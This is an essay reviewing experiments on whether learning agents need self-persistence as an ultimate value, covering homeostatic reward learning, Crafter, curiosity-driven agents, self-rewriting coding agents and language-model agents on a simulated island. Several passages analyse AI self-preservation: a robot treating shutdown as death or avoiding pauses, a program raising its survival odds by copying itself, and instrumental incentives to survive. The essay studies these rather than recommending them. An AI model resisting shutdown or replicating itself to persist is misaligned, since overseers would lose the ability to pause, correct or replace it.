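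A designer who doesn't want to rely on the environment can add curiosity directly. *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation* (2018) does this by including a reward for gaining information, which gives the robot something to do when its needs are met. A similar bonus helped the worm-hunting bird of Singh and colleagues. But Keramati and Gutkin's proof no longer applies to the combined reward. They explain overeating in people by adding a bonus that doesn't depend on the drive. If very tasty food earns a fixed extra reward, the agent keeps eating past its set point and settles at a higher level.

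Curiosity can pull a robot off its set point in the same way. Suppose its drive is the square of its battery deficit, and each trip to look at something new uses one unit of charge and earns a bonus of 7. With a full battery, the first trip raises the drive from 0 to 1, for a net reward of 6. The second trip raises the drive by 3 and the third by 5. The fourth would raise it by 7, which cancels the bonus. If the robot considers only one trip at a time, it will explore until it is three units short of a full charge. That may suit its owners, but its ultimate value now combines persistence and curiosity. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending their theory to rewards with no homeostatic system behind them, such as novelty, remains a key challenge.

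### Which self persists

For an animal, the boundary that these formulas presuppose is roughly its skin. A household robot also has a body, but most of what distinguishes it from other robots of the same model is software, which engineers can copy, pause and retrain. "Self-persistence" could refer to the robot's weights (the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts), to the program while it is running, to its memory of the household, or to its goals. These come apart in ordinary maintenance:

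| What the robot tries to preserve | It is switched off overnight | Engineers copy it to a new body and wipe the old one | Engineers retrain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | They survive | They survive | They change |
| The running process | It stops | It ends | It ends if retraining requires a restart |
| Its memory of the household | It survives | It survives if they copy it | It survives if they keep it |
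| Its goals | They survive | They survive | They survive if training leaves them alone |

The choice of what the robot should preserve affects whether it learns. A neural network learns by changing its weights, so a robot that valued its exact weights above everything would have to refuse to learn. Valuing its memory is more compatible with learning, since new memories needn't erase old ones. But a robot whose only goal was to keep its records could store them safely and never go into another room. A robot that valued the running process would treat every night's shutdown as death, or at least as an injury.

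If self-persistence is a robot's ultimate goal, defining its self by its goals is circular. The robot would be trying to preserve the goal of preserving that goal, which gives it no reason to learn about storms or anything else. Goals look like the most promising way to define the self, because a machine can change its weights and its body and still pursue the same goals. But the definition has content only if the robot has some other goal worth preserving, and that goal could have motivated the learning without self-persistence.

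Each formula requires a prior choice about what counts as persisting. Yoshida's survival signal needs a test for being alive, and Keramati and Gutkin's drive needs a list of internal quantities. The time unit for the discount factor γ also matters. If γ applies to each step on which the program runs, pausing a robot overnight doesn't reduce its discounted return, because it takes no steps while it is off. If γ applies to hours on the clock, the pause reduces the value of later rewards, which gives the robot a reason to avoid it.

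Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that an agent could draw the boundary of its own self. In their account, the self extends as far as the agent's reliable control, and it can grow to include parts of the world, even other agents, that behave predictably and in coordination with it. The robot's self might then include its charger and the family member who repairs it, but not an identical robot in another city with which it has no contact. This definition fits a machine better than a fixed list of parts, but it makes the objective less definite, since the robot could protect its "self" by changing what the self includes.

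Copying also changes the odds of survival. A robot with a 1% risk of failure per step has a 36.6% chance of lasting 100 steps. If an identical copy runs elsewhere with the same, independent risk, and the robot counts either one's survival as its own, the chance rises to 1 − 0.634², or 59.8%. That is almost as much as it would gain by halving its risk per step. With five robots in all, the chance is about 90%. A program can therefore improve its odds by making copies, without learning anything about the house it works in, whereas an animal has to learn more about its predators and its food.

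## Experiments with learners that must maintain themselves

A formula for self-persistence sets an agent's aim, but how much the agent learns also depends on its body and surroundings. Researchers have tested several such formulas in simulated worlds, ranging from simple ones with little more than food and poison to a survival game with tools, monsters and dangerous nights.

### From food and poison to whole-body movement

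Yoshida trained agents with a reward based on the chance of survival. The agents got no explicit reward for eating, so they had to find out which objects helped them. They learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal quantities steady, even in worlds they perceived visually.

A reward of one point per meal would probably have taught these learners to eat too, but not when to stop. However, telling food from poison is a much narrower task than learning in every domain.

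*Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, 2023) notes that early work on homeostatic rewards was limited to small problems. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) gave an agent a body that it had to control with continuous motor commands. Its rewards came only from information available within the agent, and it learned to move in ways that kept its body stable. The paper also compared several ways of defining the reward and found that the best was the change in the drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula.

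A homeostatic agent can fail because of how its designer wrote the reward, even when the value behind the reward stays the same. A designer can reward each fall in the drive (the change version) or subtract the drive itself at every step (the penalty version). Both versions rank the agent's plans in the same order if its life is endless and γ is below 1, but they can disagree when death ends the trial. Suppose a robot's drive will stay at 4 for the next 100 steps unless the robot throws itself down the stairs, which raises the drive to 10 and ends the trial. Without discounting, the penalty version gives −400 for carrying on and −10 for the stairs, so it favours the stairs. The change version gives 0 for carrying on and −6 for the stairs, so it favours carrying on. This may be only part of the reason why the change version did best.

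*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) explains why such agents learn to move. A hungry body can't restore its own energy, so the agent has to reach food, and it learns whole-body movement as a side effect. The paper reports that similar learners have since worked with camera-like images and in real-world systems. However, movement is useful for almost any goal, so a reward for touching a distant ball would also give the agent a reason to learn to walk.

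*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) examines whether an agent's several needs should all feed into one drive. The agent lived in a grid where each square held different amounts of several resources. It perceived only the nine squares around it and its own internal levels, which fell at a constant rate. It had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were running down. The agent did better when each need had its own learner. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin describe a similar result from a 2023 study by Dulberg and colleagues, where the separate learners compete to choose the next action. These results count against the idea that a learner's needs must all serve one explicit higher aim, although every need in these agents still concerned the upkeep of the same body.

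### Crafter and its two kinds of reward

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Each game takes place on a new map of 64 × 64 squares with grassland, forests, lakes and caves. The player's food, water and rest levels fall over time, and when any reaches zero, the player starts to lose health. Zombies and skeletons also reduce health, and more zombies appear at night, so a sleeping player needs shelter. The game ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. Hafner included these survival demands because agents in many earlier test worlds could survive by doing nothing.

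The game has 22 achievements, including drinking water, eating a cow, defeating a zombie and making tools. Some depend on others. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and the player can't mine stone without a wooden pickaxe.

Crafter's standard reward at each step is

1 × (achievements unlocked for the first time in this game) + 0.1 × (change in health points).

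Health has a maximum of nine points, so a player that goes from full health to death loses 0.9 in reward, which is less than the value of one achievement. Dying carries no further penalty, but a dead player can't unlock more achievements. The standard reward therefore gives an agent a small direct incentive to stay healthy and a potentially much larger instrumental one.

Hafner trained several algorithms on this reward for a million steps each. The score combines the percentage of games, sᵢ, in which the agent unlocked each achievement:

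score = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1.

Because of the logarithm, occasional success at a new task raises the sum more than improvement at a task the learner already does well. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds ln 2, or 0.69, while raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95% adds only 0.05.

| Player | Score | Average total reward per game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 |
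| DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Rainbow, another standard algorithm | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Rainbow learned to drink and find food. PPO occasionally made stone tools as well, and DreamerV2 made them more often and sometimes grew fruit to eat.

In *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, researchers trained an agent in Crafter solely to keep its internal state in balance. It learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters, with no separate reward for any of these. This is the most varied set of skills that a purely homeostatic reward produced in the experiments discussed here. It shows that regulating a few bodily quantities can be enough to organise several different activities.

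The study does not show that homeostasis works better than the standard reward. Its abstract lists behaviours without success rates, so it gives no score to compare with Hafner's. Hafner's agents, trained on the standard reward, also built houses, along with tunnels, bridges and plantations. Shelter is useful to any player that has to survive the night, whether it is rewarded for staying healthy or for making a pickaxe.

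Collecting diamonds would distinguish the two better. None of Crafter's tools requires a diamond, so an agent that values only its internal levels has no reason to look for one. The standard reward increases with the first diamond collected in each game, even though diamonds do nothing for the player's body. If a homeostatic agent regularly collected diamonds, it would have learned something its needs did not require.

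The amount of training also matters a lot. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrote Crafter to run about 250 times faster. In the rewritten game, PPO earned about 90% of the maximum reward when trained for a billion steps instead of a million. The results aren't strictly comparable, because the rewrite differs slightly from the original and can describe the surroundings in symbols instead of images. Even so, PPO went from a handful of skills to most of the game without a new ultimate value. A fair test of homeostasis would need to give both agents the same algorithm, inputs and number of steps.

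### Learning how to learn

An agent in Crafter improves over many games as training changes its network. A learner that faces new situations must also adapt within a single life. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested whether training with a homeostatic reward can produce a network that still adapts this way after its weights stop changing.

The agent chooses among three dispensers, only one of which holds food, or rests. The right dispenser delivers food 90% of the time, and on each step there is a 1% chance that the food will move. Energy has a set point of 0. It falls by 0.05 on every step and rises by 0.12 with each meal, and the agent dies if it leaves the range from −1 to 1. The reward is

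100 × (energy² before the step − energy² after it),

with a small additional penalty for any action except resting, which makes the behaviour easier to see in a graph.

An agent that starts at its set point and finds no food dies after about 20 steps. One that starts there and always eats from the right dispenser dies of overeating after about 17 steps on average. To stay balanced, the agent has to choose the right dispenser on about 46% of steps, since 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.12) ≈ 0.46. The food moves about once every hundred steps, and the agent then has to find it again before its energy runs out.

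Yoshida froze the networks at intervals during training and measured how long the agents survived, up to a limit of 2,000 steps. An agent whose only input was its energy level survived only if the food happened to stay in one place. An agent that also received its previous action, and had a network with memory, could detect that a dispenser had stopped delivering and switch to another. It did even better when given its last four energy readings. A conventional agent that also received its previous reward learned fastest and soon reached the limit.

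The result supports part of Horibe and Yoshida's hypothesis, since the agent learned to explore without a reward for curiosity. But all the agents had the same homeostatic reward, so the difference came from the information they received about their recent past. Yoshida also borrowed from earlier work by Jane Wang and colleagues, who found that networks with memory could learn to explore when trained on ordinary rewards. Self-maintenance was one way to train this ability, and the experiment gives no reason to think it was the only one.

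### A classifier that changes its own learning rate

In Yoshida's dispenser task, hunger does not impair an agent's network before the agent dies. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven wanted a learner whose decisions affect its ability to learn.

The learner is a small neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Its learning rate determines how much each example changes its weights. At regular intervals, such as every hundred images, the network can "ingest" a digit, which changes the rate, or reject it. Digits from 0 to 4 can lower the rate, and those from 5 to 9 can raise it. Suppose the network reads the latest digit as a 7, which would raise the rate from 0.005 to 0.0055. It trains one simulated copy of itself on recent images at the higher rate and another at the current rate. If the copy with the higher rate classifies those images more accurately,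 the network accepts the change.

The researchers then made the categories unstable by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. After one swap, every image of a zero might count as a nine, and vice versa. They compared the self-regulating network with one that kept a constant learning rate and one whose rate changed at random. They ran each comparison 20 times and also used a set of clothing images.

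With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate and the self-regulating network was slightly behind. The gap stayed small up to about 10 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, or one every hundred images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected by chance with ten categories, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The self-regulating network also had the best average accuracy when calm and unstable periods alternated. It raised its learning rate quickly in unstable periods but lowered it slowly afterwards, which may have reduced its accuracy in calm periods.

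This is good evidence that a network can benefit from adjusting how fast it learns. The evidence for "need" is weaker, because the network with a constant rate stayed at its starting value of 0.005, and a higher constant rate might have coped better with frequent swaps. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their design with Adam, a common method for adjusting the size of learning steps.

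The pseudocode that Man and colleagues published also conflicts with their account of the network's vulnerability. They say that misreading a digit can make the network predict the digit's effect wrongly, but in the pseudocode the effect depends on the network's own reading rather than the true label. If the network misreads a 2 as a 7, it tests an increase in the learning rate and, if it accepts the digit, gets that same increase. A useful control would let the network test both a higher and a lower rate without tying either to a digit. If that version did equally well, the benefit would come from tuning the learning rate rather than from depending on the digits.

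Man and colleagues describe the aim as "simply to keep playing the game". But the network accepts whichever rate gives higher accuracy on recent images, and no mistake can end the game. The experiment therefore tests self-regulation for the sake of accuracy more than self-persistence as an ultimate value.

### Reward functions that change

Yoshida's agents keep the same reward function throughout training. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, argues that a fixed reward function limits how far a learner can adapt, because when circumstances change, the learner can find a new way to earn the same reward but can't stop pursuing it.

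Suppose a manufacturer rewards its household robots for polishing the floor, and a new polish damages their wheels. The robots will keep polishing, because the reward for it is fixed and they get none for keeping their wheels intact. Bailey tested a method called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation) in a world where creatures could face a similar problem.

The creatures, called Ents, live in a simulated ecosystem with a base of 20 by 20 metres. Plants grow using light. Ents eat plants and one another, turn inedible fruit into cakes, and exchange items such as coins. Everything they do uses energy. When an Ent has used up its fat, its body starts to consume itself, and the Ent dies once its mass falls below a minimum. Ents can also die from injury, predators or old age.

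The Ents' reward function has several weighted parts. An Ent inherits the weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each part will provide over time. Its own experience modifies the weights and expectations, and it passes on the modified versions when it becomes a parent. Its descendants may therefore value different things from its ancestors without any programmer intervening.

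In the experiments, the population gave up a behaviour that was initially rewarding but harmful, increased a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new items in its world. Bailey did not reward the Ents explicitly for surviving. Rewarding novelty was an alternative, but Bailey expected it to make agents abandon useful behaviour for something newer.

This is some evidence against the built-in claim, since the population kept adapting while the weights on its rewards changed. A defender could reply that the rule for changing the weights was built in and stayed fixed. Death also affects which weights last, because an Ent that starves before reproducing passes nothing on. As in Shkolnikov's virtual worlds, survival can shape what a population does without being a goal for any individual. Bailey doesn't claim that the process will find the best possible rewards. The tests also involved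 particular changes within one ecosystem, not learning across many domains.

### Homeostatic Continual Learning

The designers of these experiments chose what information their agents receive. Yoshida's food-seeking agent, for example, did much better once its input included its previous action. *Homeostatic Continual Learning* (Jin, 2026) proposes a way an agent could discover for itself which information it needs. The agent has an "intent", a condition to keep at a certain value, such as not going hungry.

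In Jin's example, an agent manages a group of computer servers. It has to keep the response time at 0.011 while using as few servers as possible. It receives data on the arrival rate of packets, their size and two irrelevant quantities. At first, every packet has size 20, so the agent learns to set the number of servers from the arrival rate alone. At step 40, the size jumps to 30.

If 200 packets arrive per unit of time, the workload rises from 200 × 20 = 4,000 to 200 × 30 = 6,000. Each server can handle 100 units, so the agent now needs more than 60 servers instead of more than 40. Its old policy gives the wrong response time, so the agent searches for a new policy. After meeting the new conditions 30 times, it checks the data streams it had been ignoring for any that changed when the old policy failed. It identifies packet size, adds it to its model and keeps both policies, one for each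 size. When the two sizes later appear together, the agent picks the right policy each time.

Jin has not implemented the method at scale. The test consists of one simulated group of servers with two conditions, and it assumes that only one relevant feature changes at a time. Jin lists a neural-network version, larger implementations and a way for the agent to correct its errors as future work.

The example supports the relevance step of the shared-context argument, since the agent uses its aim to decide which data to investigate. Despite the method's name, the aim concerns the service, not the agent's own survival. Jin ends by asking whether designers should give agents a "root intent", by analogy with the persistence of genes, and leaves the question open.

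### Separating self-maintenance from other values

None of these experiments compares two learners that differ only in whether they value their own maintenance. The homeostatic experiments varied the form of the reward, the agent's inputs or the number of learners inside the agent, but every agent had bodily needs to satisfy. Man and colleagues included networks without self-regulation, but their experiment compared ways of setting a learning rate. Crafter's standard agents are also unsuitable as a control because their reward already includes health.

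Researchers could run a better comparison in Crafter by training three copies of the same algorithm for the same number of steps, rewarding one only for achievements, one only for maintaining its internal levels, and one for both. The first agent would probably still protect its health, because it can't unlock achievements after it dies. The comparison should therefore measure how many new skills each agent learns as well as how long it survives.

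*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a way to combine the two kinds of reward, by subtracting a cost for internal instability from the reward for a task:

reward = task reward − w × internal cost.

Here w is a weight that the experimenter can set to zero to create a control agent. The framework's stated aim is to keep task success from making up for severe internal instability, but subtraction alone does not guarantee this. Suppose w is 1, a spotless kitchen earns 10 points and overheating a motor subtracts 6. The robot still gains 4 points if it damages itself while cleaning the kitchen. To give self-maintenance absolute priority, the designer would need a strict limit, or a penalty that grows large enough to outweigh any possible task reward.

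### Learning after the needs are met

These experiments also provide little evidence that learning continues once an agent can maintain itself. Yoshida's dispenser task caps survival at 2,000 steps, so the survival measure can't show any improvement beyond that point. Jin's agent learns nothing new while its policy works as expected. In Crafter, the agent has to keep acting because its levels always fall, but it could restore them by repeating what it already knows.

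Researchers could test whether the agent is still learning by counting the new skills it acquires once it regularly survives a full game. Each game has a new map but the same needs and rules. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin treat intrinsic motivation as a complement to homeostasis that can help an agent explore, which suggests they don't expect bodily needs always to be enough.

Jin suggests raising the target each time the agent learns to meet it. This could extend learning for a while, but in the server example, a server takes 0.01 units of time to answer a request even when there is no queue, so the agent can only improve the response time from 0.011 to almost 0.01. To keep learning after that, it would need a different target.

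### Skills outside survival

*EVAAA* (Lee et al., 2025) provides a three-dimensional world in which agents must manage food, water, body temperature and physical damage. The agents train in stages of increasing difficulty, and researchers can then test them in settings they have never seen. These tests are a step towards showing that skills transfer, because they can show whether an agent has learned more than a fixed routine. But they still concern behaviour driven by the agent's internal needs, so success would not show that the agent could learn a subject with no bearing on its survival.

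Man and colleagues' network learns to recognise digits, a task unrelated to survival. But the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of images, and they acknowledge that they only relabelled images it had already seen. A stronger test would train a homeostatic agent in a world where it must survive, then test it on something like Baldassarre's two-phase robotics tasks.

Self-maintenance might even discourage some kinds of learning. Matthews and colleagues created Craftax, a harder version of Crafter with 65 achievements and nine floors, including dangerous dungeons. In early experiments, each achievement was worth one point. Agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly, so agents learned to stay away. The researchers then made harder achievements worth 3, 5 or 8 points. An agent that valued only its bodily condition would not have that incentive.

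The agent might still have a reason to go down. Each new floor gives the player an experience point to spend on strength or dexterity, and dexterity lets it go longer without food, water or sleep. An agent that looked far enough ahead could accept a dangerous journey to gain a more durable body, but it would first have to survive such a journey to learn that it was worthwhile.

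## Experiments with learners that pursue novelty, competence or self-set goals

If a learner keeps acquiring new skills with no reward for its own upkeep, self-persistence can't be a necessary ultimate value. Researchers have built curiosity-driven learners since the early 1990s, and the latest are language-model agents that run for hours or days without an assigned task.

### From novelty search to self-set goals

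Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used novelty search to evolve controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. The usual method lets the controllers that finish nearest the exit leave the most offspring. This fails when a dead end lies close to the exit, because controllers that enter it score better than those that start along the longer route to the exit. Lehman and Stanley ignored the exit and favoured controllers that finished far from where earlier ones had finished. Once the population had filled the dead ends, only positions further along the route to the exit were new. Novelty search solved a difficult maze in almost every run, while selection for closeness to the exit rarely did.

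A learner that seeks new positions in a maze eventually runs out of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a general "learning wall", where a system stops improving because its set of challenges is finite. POET (2019) adds challenges during training. It pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses, alters the courses, and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard. XLand (2021), an earlier version of the world in which AdA learned, similarly varies the terrain, objects and rules of its games. In both systems, the learner's reward comes from the current task.

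Autotelic agents set their own goals. In IMAGINE (2020), by Cédric Colas and colleagues, a programmed partner describes in words what a simulated agent has just done. The agent uses these descriptions to learn a reward function that determines whether a sentence is true of a scene. The agent can then combine familiar words into goals the partner never mentioned, practise them and reward itself for success.

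### How learning progress chooses a goal

An agent with thousands of possible goals needs a way to choose between them. One method is to practise whatever its ability is changing on fastest. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, apply it to a language-model agent in four steps:

1. The agent attempts a goal g and records whether it succeeded.
2. It updates C(g), its estimate of its own chance of achieving g.
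3. It compares this with an older estimate: progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.
4. It usually picks the next goal with a probability proportional to progress. The rest of the time it picks at random, always at first and 20% of the time later on.

Suppose a household robot has two tasks and has reached the 20% stage. Its success rate at loading the dishwasher has gone from 90% to 92%, and its rate at folding fitted sheets from 20% to 38%. Folding accounts for 0.18 of the total progress of 0.20, or nine-tenths. The robot therefore folds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. Some weeks later it has almost mastered folding, but all that practice has made it worse with the dishwasher:

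| Time | Task | Earlier estimate | Current estimate | Progress | Chance of practising it next |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Now | Dishwasher | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Now | Sheets | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 82% |
| Later | Dishwasher | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 82% |
| Later | Sheets | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 18% |

Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the robot returns to practicing a skill it has begun to forget. It makes no progress on a task it can never do, such as guessing lottery numbers, so that task gets only the random share of practice. With a reward for surprise, the robot could instead keep guessing forever.

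Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text-only world. The agent can pick up objects, use water to grow plants, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. They gave it 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible because a necessary object was missing. Only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. The agent got a reward only for achieving the chosen goal.

After 500,000 attempts, the MAGELLAN agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category. An agent that estimated its progress on each goal separately never mastered the carnivore category. MAGELLAN did better because it uses the language model to recognise similar goals, so practice on one goal changes its estimates of progress on others. An agent given expert-made groups of goals learned even faster, because all the impossible goals were in one group, which it could quickly set aside.

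Nothing in Little-Zoo can hurt the agent, and it has no needs of its own, so this is a clear case of learning without a stake in survival. But the agent chose its goals from a list the researchers had written, and it had little left to learn once it had mastered them. The method also works less well when progress stops on every goal. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals at such a point, the agent with expert-made groups found the next learnable ones sooner. Similarly, a household robot that failed its first ten attempts to use a freeze-dryer would record no progress and would return to the machine only by random choice.

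### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change instead. It starts with one coding agent, a language model plus a program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent studies records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes an improvement and implements it by editing its own program, leaving the language model unchanged. The system then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

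Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to be picked as parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. In 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and began making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

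On SWE-bench, the best agent's lineage got worse at rounds 4 and 56 before it improved, so useful changes were still appearing late in the run. Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, and one bad edit made later improvements harder. They leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

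The improvements carried over to another test and another language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model. Both tests involve programming, so the results are evidence of sustained improvement in one domain, not of learning across domains.

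### Language models that choose their own tasks

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small language model tools for reading and writing files and asked it to propose its own tasks. The prompt told it to be curious, and it received no reward. It solved its tasks well, but they did not lead to anything further. Over several runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that check for square numbers. Such exercises are common in the text that language models train on.

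The agent also repeated tasks because it did not record that it had done them. It proposed the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store each task with its actions and the outcome. Better records made its tasks more varied without giving it any concern for itself. This weakens the argument a defender of self-persistence might draw from another of their findings, that the agent could answer questions about the program in its folder but did not recognise the program as its own. Nachkov and colleagues report observations rather than scores, and a larger model might have behaved differently.

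*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) measures how five language models and 175 people choose goals. Each player had 144 turns in an alchemy game with six potions, and on each turn chose a potion and guessed its recipe. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions, and the people received nothing extra for learning the recipes.

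People guessed correctly on 40% of their turns during the game and 64% of the time on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse on the test, because they had kept making potions they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated goals about as often as people and got nearly perfect test scores, although its survival was no more at stake than the other models'. The self-persistence view can explain why people explored more than GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B, but not why Gemini did too. Because the game has only six recipes, it can't show whether a model that explores would keep exploring.

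### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in a richer world, a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent, called Eko, controlled a body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The first message was only "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the researchers restored the island and cleared the agent's working context but kept its notes and programs. The agent's files described it as curious and easily bored.

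Thirteen agents using the model Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours each on the island. They built towers, climbed hills, arranged cubes into pictures and played versions of basketball and bowling. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block thrown during a jump went unusually high, and suspected that the block had picked up the speed of the agent's body. The agent checked by throwing another block while falling, and that block rose less than one thrown from the ground.

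Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything useful by giving them four tasks, with an hour for each. They compared the agents with 13 new ones that had the same model but empty notes.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest hill | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
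| Throw a block onto that hill from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The model's weights were the same in both groups, so the difference must have come from the notes. The researchers confirmed this by deleting particular passages. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When they removed one agent's notes on this trick, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Without its notes on throwing during a jump, another agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the hill. The designers had not known their simulator allowed this technique.

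Some of the agents' notes were wrong. One agent recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours. Another believed it had to throw blocks onto a tower instead of placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that belief. An agent can therefore remain curious and still stop learning about part of its world.

It is hard to tell how long new learning continued. The notes grew at a fairly steady rate for all 30 hours, and one agent first reached the highest hill in its last hour. But the agent that tested jumping throws spent the second half of its run laying out a different pattern each hour, such as a sundial, an octagon or the constellation Orion, which probably required few new skills. In longer sessions without the hourly reset, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The resets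 and the automatic messages therefore helped keep the agents going.

The description of Eko also told the agent that it would persist through its memory files, which a defender could take as a built-in concern with persistence. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents with a much shorter prompt that left out the description, and found no clear difference in their range of activities. The shorter prompt still mentioned that the agent's folder would persist between sessions, but it did not link exploring the island to staying in existence.

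Changing the model made a much larger difference. Agents that received the full description of Eko but used GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer activities. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. These agents also ran on different coding assistants, which may explain part of the gap, but no group had a greater stake in survival than the others.

### An agent with a list of human values

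The household agent in *Bridging Values and Behavior* has an explicit set of ultimate values. The researchers reduced Schwartz's ten categories to seven, including achievement, pleasure, stimulation and stewardship of the home. Each agent has a fixed weight wᵢ for each value, and it tries to maximise

total gain = Σ wᵢ × (gain in value i), summed over all its actions.

For example, suppose stewardship has a weight of 0.6 and pleasure 0.4. Cleaning the kitchen adds 3 units of stewardship, worth 1.8, and playing a game adds 4 units of pleasure, worth 1.6, so the agent cleans first. Cleaning the same surface again counts for less, so the agent has a reason to do something else. A language model proposes and criticises goals, and a conventional planning program works out the actions.

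The researchers tested five sets of weights, each with a rested and an exhausted agent. Their agent had an average total gain of 17.1 and used about 16 kinds of action, while four other designs had average total gains of 7.6 to 11.9 and used 7 to 11 kinds. A language model calculated the gains, and its results largely matched people's judgements of which behaviour served the values better. Because all the designs received the same descriptions of the seven values, the comparison shows the benefit of better planning but does not show whether human values work better than survival.

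One of the seven values, bodily security, concerns survival. It covers eating and resting, and an exhausted agent that valued achievement slept before it started work. More importantly, the agent can't learn what objects do. It chooses from a fixed list of possible actions and, in the researchers' example, could not discover that a bowl can serve as a lid. The experiment supports the point that several weighted values can rank an agent's options without an ultimate value above them, but it provides no evidence about continued learning.

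### When survival pays without a reward

Because of instrumental convergence, a learner can benefit from surviving even if nobody rewards it for surviving. Suppose a robot earns one point per step for examining something new and permanently stops earning when it breaks down. If the risk of a breakdown is 1% per step, it will last 100 steps on average and earn about 100 points. If it halves the risk by staying away from the stairs, it will earn about 200. When such a learner does well, its success might depend partly on the prospect of losing future reward.

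Letting a learner come back after death doesn't necessarily remove its incentive to avoid dying. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in a range of environments, including Atari video games, and hid the signal that a game had ended. Death only returned these agents to the opening scene. They still had an incentive to avoid it, because they had already learned to predict the opening well and so got little curiosity reward there.

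The Darwin Gödel Machine has a comparable pressure at the population level. An agent that damages its own ability to edit code doesn't enter the archive and leaves no descendants. The version without an archive also filtered out such agents. No agent receives a reward for staying functional, but the system continues only through agents that stay functional, much as Shkolnikov's virtual worlds continued through controllers that kept the body near food.

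The island is a better test because an Eko that falls into the sea reappears at the starting point and loses very little. One agent used this to "wear" the ring by placing it at the starting point, stepping off the edge of the island and reappearing inside the ring's hole. In Little-Zoo and the alchemy game, no action can end the player's existence.

This problem affects some versions of the self-persistence claim more than others. If a curious robot avoids the stairs so it can keep exploring, it values survival as a means, so it is still evidence against the view that survival must be the *ultimate* value. But it doesn't refute the weaker view that a learner needs something to lose. Experimenters could test that view by giving a curious learner lives of a fixed length and reviving it at a random place after every fatal accident, so that it loses neither time nor novelty by dying. If it learned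 as much as an identical learner with ordinary lives, it would not need a stake in survival even as a means.

### A value outside the learner

People made important choices in all these experiments, and one of those choices might be doing the work of an ultimate value:

| Experiment | What people chose | What the system could change |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Final position as the measure of difference | The controllers |
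| MAGELLAN | The goals and the learning-progress rule | Its skills and the order of practice |
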